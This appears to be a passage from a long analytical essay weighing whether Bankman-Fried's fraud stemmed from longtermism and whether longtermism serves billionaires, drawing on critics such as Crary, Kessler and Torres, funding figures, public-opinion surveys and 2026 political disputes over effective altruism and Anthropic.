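MacAskill's wider moral outlook forbids fraud, but a person can be a longtermist without sharing it. Longtermism holds that the long-term future is a key priority, and this claim includes no rule about how to pursue it. Bankman-Fried agreed when Cowen called him a "fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian", and a pure utilitarian has no absolute rule against theft. Longtermism made the possible benefits look enormous, and his utilitarianism removed the usual objection to obtaining them dishonestly.

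Even on those terms the fraud was a poor calculation, because it risked all his future donations, the projects that depended on them and the reputation of the people who had vouched for him. The spending does not fit the theory well either. By June 2022 the fund had given out $132 million, a small fraction of the billions he diverted. He might have told himself that he was rescuing his companies so they could fund good works later, but that excuse could justify keeping almost any business alive.

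Bankman-Fried's ethics may have been mostly public relations. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, notes that he had tried to brand himself as the world's "most generous billionaire". Bankman-Fried told Wiblin that he had given away between $50 million and $100 million so far, and that people could reasonably dismiss this as PR. He suggested checking in a year whether the amount had grown. It grew quickly, but this was a weak test, because a donor with access to other people's money can pass it without giving up any of his own.

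If Bankman-Fried had cared only about his image, he would probably have chosen more popular causes than space governance. He had also been a vegan and a utilitarian for years before he was rich. But his giving did earn him the trust of effective altruists, which helped him in business, as when MacAskill vouched for him to Musk.

A simpler explanation is also possible: Bankman-Fried was a dishonest businessman with careless habits. Some of the evidence dates from 2018, when a group of early Alameda employees left after a dispute with him. In the comments on the resignation letter, Kerry Vaughan, who had friends at the company, writes that they had complained of extreme risks and of a failure to separate investors' money from Alameda's own. One former employee disputes parts of this account but agrees about the appetite for risk. Another thinks the kind of risk mattered more. He describes "a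 flagrant disregard for legal structures and safeguards" and a tendency to let the ends justify the means, and calls what happened at FTX "fraud, plain and simple".

The same man does not blame effective altruism for Bankman-Fried's character. He always suspected that Bankman-Fried was more interested in power than in doing good. But he warns that he clashed with Bankman-Fried more than anyone and that readers should give this opinion hardly any weight.

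Ordinary fraud is the best supported of these explanations, since it requires only the conduct that the jury found and is consistent with what former colleagues remember from years earlier. This does not rule out his philosophy as a contributing cause, because he was already a committed effective altruist in 2018 and nobody can observe how he would have behaved without those ideas. He was inclined to ignore rules, and his philosophy gave him reasons to do so, which his interviewers mostly took as admirable ambition. 80,000 Hours has since added a note to the top of Wiblin's interview withdrawing its praise of Bankman-Fried as a model for other people's careers.

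## The charge that longtermism is an ideology of the rich

Critics who call longtermism an ideology of the rich make three separate claims. The first is that rich donors built the field and shaped what it studies. The second is that longtermism lets billionaires present their companies as a service to humanity and discount the harm they do now. The third is that its conclusions are wrong or dangerous, whoever holds them. Evidence for one claim may do little to support the others, because the soundness of an argument doesn't depend on the wealth of the people who make or fund it.

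### Who paid, and whose ideas they paid for

Wealthy donors' support for longtermism is easy to document. The philosopher Alice Crary notes in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) that the Future Fund committed $14 million to MacAskill's main organisation and $15 million to another he advised. In a talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026), she adds that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge as well as the Future of Life Institute. Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the institute $650 million in 2021.

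The largest regular funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz set up with his wife, Cari Tuna. Jacob Davis reports in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) that nearly $490 million of the funder's roughly $840 million in 2025 grants went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety. Global health and development received about $150 million. Davis argues that much of the AI money circulates among effective altruists, who spend it on fellowships, conferences and think tanks for one another.

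Defenders answer that who backs a doctrine does not settle whether it is true. This reply works for the argument itself, because anybody can check the step from 100 trillion future people to the value of a tiny cut in the risk of extinction, and the arithmetic does not depend on who paid the philosopher.

The argument for strong longtermism depends on estimates such as Greaves and MacAskill's guess at how much good AI safety spending does. Readers have to trust specialists' judgement on these numbers, and donors who already worried about AI chose many of those specialists. This could distort the field even if everyone in it is honest. Suppose that 20 out of 100 philosophers accept strong longtermism, and a donor pays for 20 research posts, giving 15 to philosophers who accept it and 5 to those who don't. Three-quarters of the new field will agree with the donor, although nobody has changed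 their mind.

Crary's evidence is about who paid whom, and she does not show that a grant changed anyone's findings. Her evidence gives outsiders good reason to want estimates from researchers who don't depend on these donors, but it doesn't justify assuming that the existing estimates are too high.

Crary's own history also suggests that the donors did not invent longtermism. In the 1990s Nick Bostrom joined an email list of transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome disease, ageing and the limits of human intelligence. He introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 and published his argument for protecting space colonisation in 2003. MacAskill and Ord named effective altruism in 2011, and the word "longtermism" dates from 2017. Crary concludes that longtermism itself came before effective altruism, and she complains that MacAskill's and Ord's books never mention transhumanism.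 If she is right, the basic ideas were in print more than a decade before Musk's donation and almost twenty years before the Future Fund, and the donors made them far more influential.

### The TESCREAL dispute

Émile Torres, a former longtermist, and Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist, group longtermism with older movements under the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists want to settle space and create new kinds of minds. Singularitarians expect superhuman AI fairly soon, and rationalists try to improve how people reason. Kessler (2024), in *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, explains that Gebru and Torres see hopes for space expansion and enhanced humans as common to all seven. They also place longtermism in a second wave of eugenic thought.

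Longtermism is linked to space settlement and digital minds, since Greaves and MacAskill's highest population estimate relies on both. But a person can care about the long-term future without hoping for either, as MacAskill's million-year example shows.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the label has some use. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats share unstated assumptions about voting and free speech. An outsider might likewise notice that people in Silicon Valley tend to assume that AI will transform the world and that our descendants should spread through space. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. Gebru and Torres put both Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen in the bundle, for example, although they disagree about AI. Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, wants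 to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone. Andreessen, an investor, thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths it could have prevented.

Many effective altruists are not longtermists. Peter Singer doubts that we live at a unique turning point in history. Crary reports that he thinks helping people out of poverty is about as likely to improve the long run as almost anything else, and is worth doing anyway. The term TESCREAL groups people who buy bednets for Singer's reasons with people who hope to live forever, so it is more useful for tracing who influenced whom than for working out what any one person believes.

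### What longtermism does for its backers

Crary's main charge is that longtermism is an ideology, by which she means a set of beliefs and practices that hides the injustices of the existing economic system and so helps them continue. She praises Setiya's critique of MacAskill but thinks it fails to treat longtermism as an ideology in this sense. In her view, longtermism attracts rich people because it puts the source of their wealth beyond criticism and lets them believe that their success singles them out to save the world. She accepts that many longtermists are sincere. She calls the suspicions of fraud against donors like Bankman-Fried a "sideshow", because her objection would apply even if they had earned every dollar honestly.

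Crary's main example in 2023 is climate change. MacAskill and Ord ask whether warming could end humanity, and MacAskill's best guess is that some people would survive even fifteen degrees of warming. Crary thinks this question makes billions of possible deaths look secondary. She also objects that the two philosophers propose only remedies that leave the economic system alone, such as clean energy and international agreements. MacAskill does write that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business. Crary dismisses this as "empty rhetoric" because his practical advice is to donate to effective non-profits. Her dismissal seems too quick, since donations can also pay for campaigns against oil companies.

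Musk has said of his businesses, "They are philanthropy." Crary compares longtermism to the advertising in which gas companies boast of their work with conservationists. By 2026 her main target was AI. She argues that the AI industry's talk of rogue machines draws attention away from biased algorithms, lost privacy, exploited workers and enormous energy use.

Whether this is a distraction depends on how dangerous advanced AI is. Crary doubts that language models can become agents, which she defines as beings that can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. But a machine could do great harm without reflecting in this way, and AI systems now carry out long tasks on their own. Brennan similarly says that whether people worry more about AI or climate change will depend on whether they expect AI to cause extinction within 30 years. Taking the far future seriously may strengthen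 the case for climate action, because Ord puts the chance that climate change causes extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan suggests that a longtermist who faced no bigger risks should consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes.

Kessler, a media scholar at the London School of Economics, tries to explain why longtermism appeals to technology executives in particular. He compares three ways of thinking about historical time. People who believe in progress see the present as one step on a long path from a worse past to a better future. People with the outlook historians call presentism expect catastrophe and cannot imagine a way out. Longtermists think that the future could be immense and wonderful but that our generation might lose it. Kessler argues that the longtermist view makes the past unimportant and most living people almost unimportant, while the few who can steer technology become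 extraordinarily important.

As evidence, he quotes the 2013 doctoral thesis of Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund. Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country seemed substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries are more innovative and productive. He has since added a note denying that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health should generally put worse-off people first. Crary replies, correctly, that he has not disavowed the reasoning. If indirect effects on the far future decide what matters most, saving poor people gets lower priority whenever it affects the far future less.

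Kessler is less accurate when he writes that longtermism reduces the value of people now alive. Under longtermism, each living person counts as much as each future one, but future people vastly outnumber the living. The distinction may not matter much to someone who loses aid as a result. Kessler's remedy is to bring back the histories that longtermism sets aside, such as that of the Codrington plantation in Barbados, where slavery helped to enrich All Souls College, Oxford.

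His examples of longtermism among executives vary in strength. In 2015 Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, wrote that all lives have equal value, including those of future generations, a view most people could accept. Jeff Bezos is a better example, because he says humanity must choose between stagnation on Earth and a population of a trillion in space, and he owns a space company. Still, executives have long defended their businesses as a public service by pointing to jobs, cheap goods or national defence. Kessler and Crary show that longtermism can supply this kind of justification, but not that anybody would have built a different company without it.

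### Is longtermism dangerous whoever holds it?

Torres's objection does not depend on longtermists being rich. In *Understanding "longtermism"*, Torres (2022) describes a "quasi-religious worldview" concerned with huge numbers of digital people who might live in computer simulations millions or billions of years from now. Torres warns that a paradise of that size could justify almost anything done to reach it. Crary likewise writes that the reasoning could excuse the suffering and death of millions. She concedes that not all longtermists contemplate extreme measures, but finds few safeguards in their theories.

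Brennan replies that moral philosophers often discuss repugnant cases, such as whether to tell the truth to a Nazi at the door, without acting on the answers. Longtermists mostly regard the idea of killing people for a tiny reduction in extinction risk as a paradox they need to solve. Bostrom, who isn't a standard utilitarian himself, works out in his 2003 paper what standard utilitarians should do. Brennan adds that people who work on AI safety generally think the danger is large and close, so they don't need astronomical numbers to justify their work.

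Effective altruists call the refusal to follow an argument to its extreme "getting off the crazy train". Brennan defends the practice because human reasoning is fallible, and someone who concludes that an atrocity is justified has probably made a mistake. But Brennan admits that nobody has found a principled point at which to stop. People can keep a rule against atrocities without deriving it from their theory, as most of us do. The rule offers little protection against someone like Bankman-Fried, who, on Ellison's account, did not accept such rules.

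Crary also has a deeper objection to longtermism's method. Longtermists ask whether the world is better if it contains more happy people. She considers the question empty because she thinks we can't judge right and wrong from a detached point of view that ignores history and relationships. She says her argument covers both mild and strong longtermism, but her complaint that longtermists let the number of future people outweigh present suffering applies mainly to the strong version. Against the mild version, she has to rely on her objection to detached comparison, which would also count against asking whether bednets do more good than another charity. She accepts that consequence, but many people who worry about strong longtermism will not.

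### What the public thinks

Surveys suggest that concern for future people is not peculiar to the rich. *Responsibility to future generations* combines four surveys from 34 countries and finds that people care about future generations even when this means some sacrifice by present ones. Their concern was almost unrelated to politics, age or gender. Better-off people were slightly more concerned, perhaps because poverty makes it harder to plan ahead. Further surveys from 1988 and 2008 asked 41,899 people in 31 European countries about protecting the environment. Between 25 and 79 percent expressed concern for future generations, a range that may partly reflect differences in the questions. In one survey interviewers noted whether people mentioned future generations unprompted, while in another people chose from a list of reasons.

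Most people also dislike the idea of extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, 143 of 183 Americans (78 percent) called human extinction bad. On a seven-point scale, they rated the need to prevent it 6.0 on average. They also leaned towards funding this work ahead of areas such as education and health care, with an average of 5.4. The sample is small. Extinction would also presumably kill everyone now alive, so these answers don't show how many people also regret the lives that would never begin.

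Some psychologists use the word "longtermist" for anyone with enough of this ordinary concern. *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change* calls longtermism "very much synonymous" with great concern for future generations and describes a questionnaire that sorts people on that basis. Many people could qualify without having considered whether to prioritize reducing extinction risk over providing bednets.

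Few Americans know the doctrine by name. Rethink Priorities, a think tank close to effective altruism, surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. Five percent said they had heard of longtermism, fewer than the 8 percent who said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. Twelve percent claimed to know of effective altruism, but only 1 to 2 percent could explain it even roughly. An earlier wave, *Pulse 2024*, found similar awareness. The two waves recorded these attitudes to effective altruism:

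| Respondents | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, could explain it clearly | 51% | 38% |
| 2024, could explain it at least roughly | 70% | 22% |
| 2025, could explain it (both standards) | 65–70% | 20–28% |
| 2025, new to it and given a description | 57% | 7% |

The apparent improvement among people who could explain effective altruism clearly may be chance, since one to two percent of 5,600 is only about 56 to 112 people. Among those who knew of effective altruism, people who had also heard of FTX rated the movement lower, averaging 4.4 against 5.6 for the others on the strict test of awareness. The scandal may have caused this, or people who follow financial news may differ in other ways. Most Americans had no opinion of effective altruism before the collapse, and a compilation of surveys from inside the movement, *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?*, concluded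 in 2023 that the collapse had changed overall sentiment very little.

The 57 percent approval among newcomers is weak evidence about their views on longtermism, because the description they read began with finding cost-effective charities and mentioned long-term risks only at the end. Another part of the survey, in which Rethink Priorities asked Americans to rate ten causes, bears more directly on billionaires. Nuclear weapons came fourth for importance, with an average of 8.3 out of 10, but last when a separate group rated their support for charitable donations to the same causes. Perhaps people think that preventing nuclear war is a job for governments, in which case they can share the longtermists' fears without wanting rich donors to take charge of the problem.

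### The charge in 2026

In September 2026 the Trump administration began its own campaign against effective altruism. Dario Amodei had just called for slower AI development, and shares in chip companies had fallen. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that one of its under secretaries, Emil Michael, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, and his former AI adviser David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for regulations that could hold America back. *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Singer, 2026) reports that an internal White House memo accused the movement of "putting shrimp over families". Singer answers that charities recommended by evaluators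 such as GiveWell have received $1.4 billion and should save more than 340,000 lives.

Critics on the left did not come to the defence of effective altruism. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, Futrelle (2026) ridicules the administration's conspiracy theory but considers the movement's real excesses far worse than its fear of AI. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement as a justification for oligarchy.

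Anthropic gave critics a new reason for concern. Its stock market launch in November valued it at around $1.5 trillion, and its founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Before the launch, Torres (2026) predicted in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that it would send billions of dollars to effective altruism, and called Anthropic "basically an EA organization". According to Kessler, the company's early money did come largely from Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. But Scribner notes that neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist.

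Gifts on this scale raise Crary's complaint that large private foundations shape public life with tax advantages and almost no accountability to voters. That is a serious objection to billionaire philanthropy in general, and it would apply just as much if the founders spent everything on bednets.

The administration's attacks raise a difficulty for the claim that longtermism serves tech wealth, because people influenced by longtermism want to slow the industry down. Sacks's explanation is that companies like Anthropic talk about safety so that regulation will hurt their competitors. Crary's is that most AI leaders who warn of disaster still insist on building the technology, and the warnings make them look like its responsible guardians. Either could be true of a company that asks for rules it can easily meet. Both fit less well when a company calls for a slowdown that would apply to itself,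 and neither fits Yudkowsky, who would accept air strikes on data centres that defied a ban on AI research.

The belief that AI could decide humanity's future doesn't determine what to do about it. One person may conclude that good people must build it first, and another that nobody should build it. A billionaire can pick the conclusion that suits his company, so longtermism can serve tech wealth when he invokes it, but it can threaten that wealth when Yudkowsky does. Critics who count both building AI and trying to stop it as service to the rich have made their claim impossible to test. The Anthropic founders' donations could test the claim that longtermism serves the rich. If groups that depend on this money campaign for limits that would cut the value of Anthropic's shares, the claim will look weaker, and if they never do, it will look much stronger.
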